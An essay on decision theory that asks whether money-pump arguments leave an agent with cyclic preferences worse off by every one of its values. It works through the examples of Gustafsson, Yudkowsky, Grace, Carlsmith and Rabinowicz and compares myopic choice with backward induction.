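# Does a money pump leave an agent worse off by every one of its values?

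## What a money pump is and why the choice of standard matters

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it gets to what it gives up, and the last trade returns it to what it had at the start, minus the payments. Philosophers and economists mostly use the idea to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational, no matter what the preferences are about. The idea is also attractive because people often hold conflicting values, and it is hard to say that such a person has done badly without taking sides among those values. A money pump seems to be a loss that everyone can recognize whichever values they favor.

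The stock example of a money pump concerns a professor and a dean. In the version in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), it is 1955 and the dean has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor has A but prefers C, which pays much more, so he gives the dean a $20 bribe to swap them. He prefers B to C, since B carries more prestige for only slightly less pay, so he pays another $20 to swap again. He prefers A to B for the same reason and pays a third $20. He then has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean offers him C again.

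The story goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. In their version, the professor is a Mr. S., the dean is a "cynical department head", and a swap costs $25. They make a slightly different point, that Mr. S. has no rational choice. A rational choice, they say, picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. The bribes come in afterwards, and the story stops when Mr. S. has paid twice and the department head is opening a third negotiation. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, dates the money-pump argument to this paper. Gustafsson doubts that the paper was meant to show anyone paying for what he could have kept for free, which fits the fact that the story stops before Mr. S. returns to the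 job he started with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the basic idea to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in the 1920s that a person who breaks certain rules of probability and preference will buy a bet that loses whatever happens. The name "money pump" dates from 1965. Gustafsson has since put the argument to a more ambitious use, defending most of the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. On this theory, a rational agent ranks options by their probability-weighted average utility.

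### Preferences, gaps and cycles

A preference, in this literature, is a comparison that an agent makes between two options. Someone who likes tea better than coffee prefers tea to coffee. The formal definitions start from a weaker relation, "at least as preferred as", and build three others out of it:

- The agent *prefers* X to Y if X is at least as preferred as Y but the reverse doesn't hold.
- The agent is *indifferent* between X and Y if each is at least as preferred as the other.
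- The agent has a *preference gap* between X and Y if neither is at least as preferred as the other.

Two cups of coffee that differ by a single grain of sugar are a good example of indifference, since nobody can taste the difference. Gustafsson's example of a gap is an apple and an orange. A person may find their qualities too different to compare, so she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

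These two conditions look alike from the outside, because in both the person has no preference and might take either option. They differ in how she responds when one option gets slightly better or worse. A *souring* of an option is the same option made slightly worse in a respect the agent cares about, and a *sweetening* is the option made slightly better in such a respect. If A is an apple, the same apple with a bruise is a souring, A-, and the apple plus a dime is a sweetening, A+. If she was indifferent between the apple and the orange, she will prefer A+ to the orange, but if she had a gap, she may still have no preference.

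The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a weightier example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the legal career were slightly improved, it still wouldn't seem better than the musical one, as it would if the two had been exactly equal. This suggests that neither career is better and that they aren't equal either. But some philosophers think that one is better, or that the two are equal, and that the person doesn't know which. Others think "better" is too vague for there to be an answer in such cases.

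Preferences with at least one gap are *incomplete*. This is common and often harmless. A diner who knows she wants the soup never has to rank the other four starters.

*Cyclic* preferences are stranger, because the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, as the professor does. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker compares one, two and three lumps of sugar. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so for her health she prefers one to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one.

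### Where the cycles come from

The drinker's concern for her health is consistent, and so is her sweet tooth. The professor's two standards are also each consistent. He ranks the contracts A, B, C by rank and C, B, A by money. Each of these standards is a *value*, meaning one of several standards by which an agent ranks outcomes, consistent on its own though it may conflict with the others. The cycle appears only when he combines the two values in a *choice rule*, going by rank when the salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart.

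More reasonable rules do the same. Suppose a tenant judges three flats by rent, size and distance from work, and prefers one flat to another if it wins on at least two of these. The flats rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on size; and C, A, B on distance. Flat A then beats B on rent and distance, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and distance. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, with one person's three criteria in place of three voters.

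A more cautious tenant with the same three values might prefer one flat to another only when it is better by all three. None of these flats is better than another by all three, so she has no preference between any two of them, whereas the majority rule produced a cycle. Lowering the rent of one flat by a few dollars won't help her choose, either. Whether an agent's preferences are cyclic or incomplete therefore depends on her choice rule as well as her values.

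*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives much the same explanation for cycles in language models' answers. When a model must choose between items two at a time, its pooled answers can form a cycle, which the paper attributes to several competing orderings, each coherent. If each conversation draws on only one of those orderings, the cycle need not appear in any single conversation. Cycles are probably also more common in some subjects than in others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it studied rarely produced them in economic choices.

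### By whose standard?

Suppose the professor had stopped after the first swap, in which he paid $20 to become an assistant professor on $6,000. He would be $980 ahead over the first year but two grades lower in rank. Anyone who says that he did well or badly has judged him by one of these values, or has decided how many dollars a grade is worth, which also amounts to choosing a single standard. Some philosophers hold that a comparison makes no sense until one has said in what respect the two things are being compared. One career may clearly be better than another for financial stability, while nobody can rank the two for the sense of purpose they bring.

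Economists face the same difficulty when they try to say what is good for people who choose inconsistently. In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) picture a person as a hundred successive selves, the earliest of whom prefers A to B and the latest B to A, and consider rules for deciding whose preference counts. Letting the present self or the first self decide seems arbitrary from outside. A majority vote sounds fairer, but 51 short-sighted selves could outvote 49 far-sighted ones. Giving more weight to the selves from the mature and reasonable years of life requires someone to decide which years those are, and the mature selves may disagree among themselves. They quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who sees no alternative to some external standard of what makes the person's life better.

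Their selves exist one after another, whereas the professor cares about rank and money at the same time when he meets the dean. This difference doesn't seem to make the problem any easier, because each of the rules looks about as arbitrary when applied to values instead of selves.

Judging the professor by his overall preferences, the ones he acts on, instead of his values raises a problem that Davidson and colleagues saw in 1955. By those preferences, every contract on the desk is worse than some other, so walking out with A and all his money would count as a failure too. There are more sophisticated ways to judge options by cyclic preferences. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, discusses a rule that excludes an option only if some rival is preferred to it and also does at least as well against everything else on offer. This rule excludes "contract A minus $60" but not A, B or C.

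But Thoma thinks a rational agent ultimately has to serve what she calls partial attitudes, such as liking more money or less pain, rather than its overall preferences. People form overall preferences from these attitudes late in deliberation, and they can make mistakes in combining them. Partial attitudes are very nearly values in the sense used above, so we again have to ask which one to judge by.

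At the end of his visit, the professor has contract A, as he did at the start, and $60 less. He is worse off by the standard of money and exactly where he was by the standard of rank. Since no gain in rank offsets the loss, nobody has to decide how many dollars a grade is worth. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, describes a customer who trades in a circle among three flavours of ice cream and ends up "worse off financially and better off in no respect". In Thoma's account of the classic argument, agents with disorderly preferences end up with prospects that are "unambiguously bad by their own lights".

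The claim depends on the word "unambiguously", which economists have used in a similar way. *Fairness for multi-self agents* counts a division of goods as unambiguously fair only if it is fair according to every self of every person involved. This spares the economist from choosing among the selves, but in some larger economies no efficient division leaves every self of every person free of envy. A standard that requires all of an agent's values to agree will often leave it unsettled whether the agent is worse off. The claim about money pumps is that they meet this standard, because the agent ends up worse off by every one of its values.

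Whether the professor's $60 payment is such a case depends on details the story leaves out. We have to compare his start and finish by each of his values, since being worse off by one value and level by another is a weaker result than being worse off by all of them. He agreed to every swap, and that might cancel the loss. It also matters whether he would have paid if he had known from the beginning which offers were coming, whether he cares about the money, and whether he got anything in return for it. His preferences may only look cyclic and instead be incomplete, in which case nothing may have compelled him to pay.

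An agent might also do badly without paying anybody, by turning down a gain that would leave it better off by every one of its values, and a search for money pumps alone could miss that. The size of the loss matters too, and $60 is small compared with a salary of $5,000, so it also matters how long the dean could keep the pump going. If the professor is still worse off after these checks, we would have to decide whether the fault lies in his values or in the rule he used to combine them.

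## Compare the start and the end by each value

The professor ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less. There are two ways to test whether he has done badly without choosing among his values. The stronger test is whether his outcome is a *loss by every value*, meaning that it is worse by each of the agent's values than another outcome the agent could have had. The weaker test is whether it is a *dominated outcome*, meaning that it is worse by at least one value than another outcome the agent could have had, and better by none. If the professor cares only about rank and money, his outcome is dominated but isn't a loss by every value, because he has less money and the same rank.

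Each test has to compare the outcome with the same alternative on every value. Suppose the tenant who was choosing among three flats finds a fourth, which comes second on rent, size and distance from work. A different flat beats it on each criterion, so no single flat beats it on all three. She would probably be wise to take it, but a test that used a different flat for each comparison would count that choice, and nearly every other compromise, as a mistake. With a money pump, the obvious alternative is whatever the agent had at the start, because it could have kept that by turning down every offer.

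### Which test the literature uses

Most writers on money pumps use the weaker test. Gustafsson's standard pump leaves the agent with a souring of what it had, and a souring has to be worse in only one dimension the agent cares about. The agent therefore loses in at least one respect and gains in none, but it may not lose in every respect. Dougherty also uses the weaker test, since his ice-cream customer loses only money.

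Some writers apply the weaker test but describe it in words that suggest the stronger one. For example, in Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to expected utility theory, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. Yudkowsky calls her strategy "strictly dominated across all categories of fruit", but she has lost only apples. In the next paragraph he says, more exactly, that she has less of some category of fruit without any corresponding gain elsewhere.

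The weaker test can still support a serious criticism. Yudkowsky uses fruit as a less distracting substitute for a hospital administrator, who gives up the lives of eight old people to save two children and then trades children's lives for old people's at a different rate. If we replace the apples with old people and the oranges with children, the administrator lets three old people die whom he could have saved, and saves no extra child. We can see that something has gone wrong without deciding how many old people a child is worth.

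The stronger test is more common outside this literature. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) tells officials that they may be able to eliminate an option if it is less desirable than some other option across all criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes a similar condition on voting rules, under which the group must prefer one option to another whenever every voter strictly prefers it. This condition is called Weak Pareto, even though it uses the stronger test, because it restricts a voting rule only when voters are unanimous, which they seldom are.

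Irrelevant values don't change the result of the weaker test, which is one reason to prefer it. Suppose the professor also wants his home town's baseball team to win. No bribe will leave him worse off by all his values, because the dean has no influence over baseball. His outcome is still dominated, because he does equally well by that value. But the claim that a money pump leaves an agent worse off by *every* one of its values needs the stronger test, which at least one case passes.

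### Three values and a majority

Suppose an agent's three values rank three items in the same pattern as the tenant's criteria ranked her flats. Each value gives 2 points to its best item, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Value 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A dollar is worth 0.1 points by every value. The agent chooses by majority, so it makes a trade whenever the trade is an improvement by at least two of its three values. It prefers A to B because A scores higher by values 1 and 3, B to C because B scores higher by values 1 and 2, and C to A because C scores higher by values 2 and 3. Its preferences are therefore cyclic, even though each value is consistent.

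This choice rule may be fairly close to what people do. Experimenters who asked people about one pair of options at a time often found cycles in the answers. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that we should expect such cycles when people judge by many criteria. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, people prefer whichever option is better by most criteria.

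May also drew on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining several rankings into one can meet a short list of plausible conditions. One condition is that the rule must work for every possible combination of rankings. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that this condition makes sense for voters, who can change their minds, but not for moral values, each of which can rank a given set of options in only one way. Her objection may limit how far Arrow's theorem applies to a single person, but it doesn't affect this example, which needs only the one combination of rankings in the table.

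A trader offers the agent C in exchange for A and $1, then B for C and $1, and finally A for B and $1. The next table gives the gain or loss from each trade, by each value, after subtracting 0.1 for the dollar.

| Trade | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C, for $1 | −2.1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| C to B, for $1 | +0.9 | +0.9 | −2.1 |
| B to A, for $1 | +0.9 | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| **Total** | **−0.3** | **−0.3** | **−0.3** |

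In the first trade, for instance, the agent swaps the best item by value 1 for the worst. This loses 2 points by that value, and the $1 payment brings the loss to 2.1. By each of the other two values, the agent gains 0.9 points after the payment. Each of the three trades is an improvement by two values, so the agent accepts them all. It ends up with A and $3 less, which is 0.3 points worse by every value, so the pump passes the stronger test.

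The verdict uses only the column totals, and each column concerns a single value. Each row also adds up to −0.3, but this would show that every trade was a mistake only if a point by one value were worth a point by another. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, and it isn't obvious that we can add a tenant's points for rent to her points for distance either.

The agent's own choice rule agrees with the verdict. In a direct choice between A and A minus $3, all three values favour A, so a majority does too. But the agent never faces that choice. It compares A with C, C with B, and B with A minus another dollar, and it ends up with something that it would have refused if the trader had offered it at the start. (An agent that required all three values to agree would have refused each of these trades.)

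### Why the items cancel

The loss doesn't depend on the particular scores. Take any one value, and write s(A), s(B) and s(C) for the scores it gives the three items and w for what a dollar counts. The three trades change the agent's position, by that value, by these amounts:

- A to C: s(C) − s(A) − w
- C to B: s(B) − s(C) − w
- B to A: s(A) − s(B) − w

When we add them up, each item's score appears once with a plus sign, where the agent receives the item, and once with a minus sign, where it gives the item up. The scores cancel, leaving −3w. They also cancel in a cycle of any length, because the agent gives up every item it receives along the way and at the end gets back the item it gave up first. If the payments total P dollars, the net change is −wP, which is a loss by every value for which w is greater than zero.

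The total loss is the same however strongly a value favours one item. Suppose value 1 gave A 20 points instead of 2. By value 1, the first trade would then be a loss of 20.1 and the last a gain of 18.9, but the total would still be −0.3. It also doesn't matter when the agent pays. In Gustafsson's standard pump, the agent pays with the last trade, and in Yudkowsky's pizza example, with the first.

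The cancellation also explains why a consistent agent doesn't end up worse off in this way by following its preferences. If the total for a value is negative, at least one of the trades was a loss by that value. So an agent with only value 1 would have refused to swap A for C. To complete the cycle, the agent needs a choice rule that overrides each of its values at least once. In the example, majority rule overrides each value exactly once.

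This comparison doesn't require points. The agent starts with A and some money and ends with A and less money. Any value that ranks more money above less, when everything else is the same, will rank the end below the start. A value that doesn't count money at all will rank them level, so for an agent with such a value, the outcome is dominated but isn't a loss by every value. The item and the agent's values must also stay the same from start to end. If Dougherty's customer trades slowly and gets her vanilla back half melted, she ends up with worse ice cream as well as less money.

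Unlike most comparisons, this kind doesn't require a complete list of the agent's values. A worked example in the Government Analysis Function's guide shows why a complete list usually matters. Four of the options dominate option A, and two dominate option E. The Government Analysis Function warns that it would be premature to eliminate either, because the criteria leave out cost, and an option that is worse by every listed criterion may still be the cheapest.

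We could easily make the same mistake about a person by judging her choice of flat on rent, size and distance when she also cares about living near her mother. But a full cycle of trades returns her to the flat she started with, which is as near to her mother as before. A value we have overlooked can count in favour of the outcome only if it favours having less money or depends on something that happened during the trades.

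### Stopping partway

The changes cancel only over a full cycle. The next table compares the agent's position after each trade with its position at the start. The last row adds a fourth trade, where the agent swaps A for C again.

| Trades made | What the agent has | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and $1 less | −2.1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| 2 | B and $2 less | −1.2 | +1.8 | −1.2 |
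| 3 | A and $3 less | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 4 | C and $4 less | −2.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

After one trade, the agent is better off by two of its values and worse off by the third. After two trades, it is better off by one and worse off by two. Neither position is worse than the start by either test, so judging whether the agent has gained or lost requires choosing among its values. Majority rule counts the first position as better than the start and the second as worse, but this only restates the agent's preferences for C over A and A over B.

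The professor's values are divided in the same way if he stops after his second swap. He is then an associate professor, one grade lower than at the start but $460 ahead over the first year. The 1955 story of Mr. S. also stops at this point, before the loss is clear. Alice's loss, too, is clear only after three trades. She has no apples and 3 oranges after the first trade and 2 of each after the second, so until the third she has fewer apples than at the start but more oranges.

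After the fourth trade, the agent is again better off than at the start by two of its values, though by less than after the first trade. But it is worse off by all three values than if it had stopped after the first trade, because it has C in both cases and has now paid $4 instead of $1. Once it has gone all the way round, everything it receives is something it had before, when it had more money. Further trades of this kind therefore can't remove the loss, though they can hide it from someone who compares the agent's position only with the start.

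A partial cycle may also be a loss by every value if there was a cheaper way to reach the same item. Suppose the agent stops after two trades, with B and $2 less, and the trader would have given it B directly for A and $1. By every value, B for $1 is better than B for $2. The agent wouldn't have accepted the direct swap, since it prefers A to B, but it could have. So we can't judge a partial cycle without knowing what else was on offer. In a full cycle, we already know the agent had a better option, which was to keep what it started with.

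### Yudkowsky's pizza

Yudkowsky claims something broader than a loss by every value. In his example, a person prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Before the pineapple slice arrives, he accepts a free change to onion and then another back to mushroom. He gets the same mushroom slice he would have had anyway and is a penny poorer. Arbital's reference page *Coherence theorems* starts the story with pineapple and reaches the same result.

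Yudkowsky doesn't say where these preferences come from, and there may be no separate values behind them. So he considers how the person might turn them into a consistent ranking. Three toppings can be ranked from best to worst in six ways, and he observes that a person with any of these rankings would avoid paying to go in circles. The person in the story has therefore done badly "no matter how it shakes out". Yudkowsky adds that this doesn't tell anyone which topping to like best.

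He is right, because whatever scores a ranking gives the three toppings, the gains and losses cancel over the full circle and leave only the lost penny. Each ranking also rules out at least one of the swaps. Someone who likes onion best, then pineapple, then mushroom would pay for the first swap and accept the second, but he would refuse to give up onion for mushroom. Yudkowsky notes that there are more than six rankings if a person can be indifferent between toppings. There are thirteen, and none of the extra seven would lead anyone to pay for the full circle either.

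"However the person sorts it out" covers more rankings than "by every value". In the three-value example, the agent's values are the three of the six possible rankings of A, B and C that keep two of its three preferences. The other three rankings, such as C, B, A, keep only one preference and match none of the agent's values. The full cycle is a loss by those rankings too, so even if the agent changed its mind completely about the items, it would still have reason to regret losing the $3.

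Like the test by values, the claim holds only for a complete circle. If the person keeps the pineapple slice, he is ahead by three of the six rankings (as long as the improvement is worth a penny to him) and behind by the other three.

It also assumes that the person wants to keep his penny, which doesn't follow from the six rankings, since they cover only toppings. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a note that he takes the person to prefer more money to less. He suggests that a reader who objects can think of the penny as the time spent moving slices around, which the person could have used for something else he wants. The phrase "no matter how it shakes out" also presupposes that the person has some reason to sort out his preferences, which he might deny, given that he wanted every swap he made.

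## Decide whether the agent's own trades cancel the loss

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that it is hard to fault Yudkowsky's pizza customer because he wanted every swap he made. He preferred pineapple to mushrooms enough to pay the penny, and then he got two more changes that he also liked. By his own preferences, these improvements made up for the penny. Anyone who tells him to reform is appealing to his preference for keeping the penny and asking him to give up another preference. Grace asks why he should listen to that one and ignore the rest.

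### An apple worth $1 and $2

In Grace's simpler example, an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Each valuation is consistent on its own, so we can treat them as two values. Suppose the agent accepts any trade that breaks even or better by at least one of them. Then it will sell an apple for $1 and buy one back for $2.

| Trade | If an apple is worth $1 | If an apple is worth $2 |
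|---|---|---|
| Sell an apple for $1 | 0 | −$1 |
| Buy an apple for $2 | −$1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−$1** | **−$1** |

Each trade is neutral by one valuation and costs $1 by the other, so the round trip costs $1 by each. Neither valuation counts either trade as a gain, so nothing offsets the loss.

In the three-value example, the total for each value already included the gains. So nobody has ignored the agent's preferences about the items to favour its preference for money.

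The agent could also make a profit with the same two valuations. If it buys an apple for $1 and sells it for $2, each trade is again neutral by one valuation, but the round trip gains $1 by both. Judging a round trip by each valuation separately therefore distinguishes a bad one from a good one.

Grace lets the agent use one valuation for one step and the other for the next, and she treats everything it can reach this way as equally good. Suppose the agent starts with four apples and sells two of them for $1 each, leaving it with two apples and $2. It then sells an apple for $1 and buys one for $2, losing $1. After doing this twice, it has two apples and no money. Every step was neutral by one of the valuations, so in this sense the agent is indifferent between four apples and two.

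Similar steps lead to any other number of apples and any sum of money. The confusion also spreads to other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth both one apple and two apples. Grace compares this to logic, where a single contradiction lets you prove anything, but she thinks some agents might be able to confine the inconsistency to a small area.

### Separate values or one long chain

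By either valuation alone, going from four apples to two is a loss, of $2 by the first and $4 by the second. But the trades, linked together, imply that the two positions are equal. In the pizza case, the customer's linked swaps similarly rank a mushroom slice with one penny less above the mushroom slice he started with. If he would pay again on the next round, they rank the slice with two pennies less higher still. But he prefers more money to less, which reverses this ranking.

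Grace and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about what it means to judge the customer by his own preferences. Grace chains all of those preferences together. But the chain can't show that the swaps made up for the penny, because it gives equal support to the conclusion that he'd have done better to keep his first slice.

Grace would probably accept this. She objects that an agent which can evaluate anything in any way has as much reason to become less consistent as more consistent. That is a good objection to judging from the chain of trades whether the agent is worse off, but it doesn't affect the separate totals for each value. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) also notes that such "preferences" may not deserve the name, since together they imply no ordering of outcomes.

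People don't seem to chain their preferences in this way. Grace observes that slightly inconsistent people don't act as if everything were equally good, and that they seem to get more consistent over time. One explanation is that creatures that cycle through the same choices waste energy and lose out to creatures that don't. This might explain why we meet few of them, but it doesn't give such a creature a reason of its own to change.

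AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by Grace, gives an example that supports the usual verdict much better. A company goes through three chief executives who value everything differently. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its central business. The page describes this as wasted effort, and all three executives could agree, whatever they think of textiles, because the company is in the same business as before and has less money. The executives are like separate values. The pizza story has no counterpart to them, unless the customer has reasons for his tastes that Yudkowsky didn't mention.

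The apple agent may also have a more basic fault. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis on the Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money for the person who accepts it. Lewis thought that person's fault was holding two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the same transaction. This fits the apple agent, for which selling an apple for $1 is both an even trade and a $1 loss. Lewis thought the risk of meeting a crooked bookmaker was beside the point, since there are few of them and you can refuse to deal with them.

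It fits the tenant with the three flats much less well. Flat A is both the cheapest and the smallest, so she can like its rent and dislike its size without contradicting herself. The problem arises when she combines these opinions by majority.

### Does every repair condemn the loss?

Yudkowsky claimed that the customer had done badly however he sorted out his preferences, but this is true only if he keeps his preference for money. If it were true without that condition, every consistent person he might become would regret the loss, which would answer Grace without any appeal to separate values.

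Suppose an agent starts with A and ends with A-, which is A minus a dollar. It prefers A- to B, B to C, C to A, and A to A-. These four preferences form a cycle. Dropping any one of them breaks the cycle, and the other three rank the options from best to worst.

| Preference dropped | Ranking, best to worst | Is paying for A a loss? | Preferences kept, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A- over B | B, C, A, A- | Yes | 4 |
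| B over C | C, A, A-, B | Yes | 5 |
| C over A | A, A-, B, C | Yes | 4 |
| A over A- | A-, B, C, A | No | 3 |

In the last row, the agent has come to prefer A with a dollar less (A-) to A. By that ranking, it ended up with the best of the four options. Of the 24 ways to rank four options, 12 put A- above A.

So we need a reason to keep the preference for money. For an agent with separate values, the best reason is that all of them support it. In the three-value example, two values support each of the other preferences in the cycle and one opposes it. Giving up the preference for C over A therefore goes against values 2 and 3, while giving up the preference for A over A- goes against all three.

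Dropping the preference for money also leaves in place the cycle that caused the trouble, since the agent still prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The list of four preferences left out the one for A over B and one for C over A-, which Gustafsson finds plausible in anyone who prefers C to A. The last column of the table counts all six. The ranking with A- on top reverses three of them, while each of the other rankings reverses one or two.

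This count is only suggestive, because it depends on which options we list. Dropping B over C seems to give up little partly because the list has no soured versions of B or C. The count would be a poor way to choose among the first three rows.

It would also be strange for an agent to stop caring about money only when it holds contract A. It would then value a dollar less with A than with contract B, and nothing in the story explains why. If it stopped caring about money altogether, it would be indifferent to something that helps it get almost anything else it wants. That is a practical reason to care about money, and an agent with nothing to buy could ignore it.

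### A cycle with no values behind it

Many real cycles probably do come from people's values. One reply to Grace describes three possible prizes: five lovely plates, five lovely plates plus ten ugly ones, or five plates that are merely OK. People might choose the fifteen plates over the five lovely ones because there are more of them, the five OK plates over the fifteen because they are better on average, and the five lovely plates over the OK ones because they are nicer. Nobody seems to have run this exact experiment. But if people did choose this way, the cycle would come from two ordinary wishes, for more plates and for better ones, because different comparisons draw attention to different wishes. If we charged a winner a quarter per swap, she would soon notice that three swaps had left her with the same plates and 75 cents less.

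An agent's preferences might also form a cycle with no separate values to explain it. Suppose the agent prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. Whichever option it stops at, it goes against one of these preferences, and it may care about each of them more than it cares about a dollar. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore denies that such an agent can become consistent without losing anything it cares about. He used to like money-pump arguments a lot and now likes them less, partly because of agents like this.

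Carlsmith considers the reply that each preference could have its own small utility function, in which case all of them might gain if the agent became consistent. That would turn the preferences into something like separate values, but he thinks it adds structure that the case doesn't contain. Preferring A to B may mean only that the agent takes A when the choice is between A and B, not that it wants as much "A-ness" as possible. He grants that the consistent agents it could become would all want the extra dollar, but it isn't any of those agents yet. Like Yudkowsky's claim, this concession assumes that they keep the preference for money.

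Carlsmith seems right that the agent loses something by reforming its preferences, but trading around the circle doesn't obviously avoid that loss. The agent ends up with A-, and it prefers C to A- just as it preferred C to A. If it had kept A, it would still have lacked C, but it would have had one more dollar.

But his reading of preference makes the case harder to judge. If a preference is only a disposition to choose one thing over another when offered both, the agent has acted on every preference that came up. It took C over A, B over C, and A- over B. It would also have taken A over A-, but nobody offered it that choice. On this reading, we can't say it has failed by its own preferences, because none of them is about how the whole series of trades turns out.

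We can fault the agent only if we assume that it cares where it ends up. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* makes this point about Yudkowsky's pizza story, which works only if the customer has preferences about what he finally gets.

If the agent does care where it ends up, we can sometimes fault a bare cycle without giving money special importance. Thoma discusses a rule, which Gustafsson calls the Uncovered-Choice Rule, that treats all of the agent's preferences alike. It excludes only A-, the option the agent paid to reach, because A beats both A- and B, the only option that A- beats.

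This works only with all six preferences. If the agent had just the four in the cycle, and no preference between A and B or between C and A-, each option would beat one of the others and lose to one, so the rule would exclude nothing.

The agent could also reject the rule. Levy argues that preferences between pairs needn't settle what someone would choose from a larger set, so we might have to ask the agent directly what it would choose if A, A-, B and C were all available. If it would choose anything other than A-, it has paid to reach an outcome it would not have chosen from the full set, and it has some reason of its own to regret the trades. An agent that would choose A- even when A was available would be very odd, but it's hard to see what in its own preferences would show that it had lost anything.

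## Check that the loss survives foresight

A consistent person can also end up back where she started with less money. Suppose she sells a concert ticket for $50, learns the next day that an old friend will be at the concert, and buys the ticket back for $60. She has the same ticket and $10 less, which is worse by any value that counts money. She lost the $10 because she didn't know about the friend when she sold the ticket, not because anything is wrong with her values or the way she combines them.

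A trader who knows which offers are coming has a similar advantage over anyone who doesn't. Rabinowicz argues in *Money Pump with Foresight* that losing to an opponent who knows more is unsurprising, and that a money pump counts against someone's preferences only if they know at least as much as the trader. So we should suppose that the trader announces the whole series of offers at the start. The agent in the three-value example decided on each offer as if it were the last, which the literature calls *myopic* choice. If it had known the whole series, it would have had less excuse for paying, but it might not have paid.

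### The standard pump stops at C

In Gustafsson's standard pump, only the last trade costs anything, and the series ends as soon as the agent turns an offer down. The agent starts with A. The trader offers C for A, then B for C, and finally A for B and $1. If the agent makes all three trades, it ends up with A-, which is A and a dollar less. With the scores from the earlier example, the possible outcomes are:

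| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A- | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An agent with foresight can use *backward induction*, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account in earlier ones. It begins with the last offer and works back:

- At the third offer, it would have B and could get A-. Values 1 and 3 favour A-, so it would accept.
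- At the second offer, it would have C. Accepting would lead to A-, because of what it would do next, and refusing would leave it with C. Values 2 and 3 favour C, so it would refuse.
- At the first offer, it has A. Accepting leads to C and refusing leaves it with A. Values 2 and 3 favour C, so it accepts.

The agent makes one trade, stops at C, and has paid nothing. Compared with A, it is 2 points worse off by value 1 and 1 point better off by each of the other two. It is therefore no longer worse off by every value, and we can't say whether it did well without choosing among its values. A professor with foresight would probably do much the same, paying $20 for the assistant professorship and refusing further trades. That leaves him in the position we couldn't judge without putting rank or money first.

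Rabinowicz shows that this holds for longer pumps of the same kind. An agent that looks ahead knows where its first trade will lead, so it makes that trade only if it prefers the final outcome to what it already has. As long as a refusal ends the offers, it can't end up with something it likes less than what it started with.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Rabinowicz gets around this with a persistent trader, who makes three offers in all and repeats any offer the agent turns down. The agent can no longer keep A by refusing once. It predicts that it will accept whatever offer comes last, reasons backward from there, and so accepts all three and ends up with A-.

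In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) describe a shorter route to the same result, which they call the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again starts with A. The trader first offers to leave it alone with A if it pays $1. If it refuses, he offers B for A, and if it refuses again, he offers C for A. Accepting any offer ends the series, and an agent that refuses all three keeps A and its dollar.

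| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | Values that favour accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | 2 and 3 |
| Second | B | C, as it predicts | 1 and 2 |
| First | A- | B, as it predicts | 1 and 3 |

At the third offer, the agent would swap A for C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and the agent prefers B. That makes the first offer a choice between A- now and B later, and it prefers A-. So even though the trader hid nothing, the agent pays the dollar at once and leaves with A-, which is 0.1 points worse than A by every value.

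Majority rule overrides each value once, as it did when the agent traded around the whole cycle, but this time two of the three overrides happen only in the agent's predictions. The agent pays $1 to avoid B, which it expects it would otherwise choose in order to avoid C. Both of those later trades would have been free.

Gustafsson condemns this kind of payment with his Principle of Unexploitability. Suppose you know which offers are coming and could keep X by turning them all down. Under the principle, it is irrational to follow a plan that leaves you with a version of X that you like less, whether or not a trader making such offers is ever likely to turn up. The principle also covers outcomes that are merely dominated, but the outcome here is worse by every value, since every value counts the dollar.

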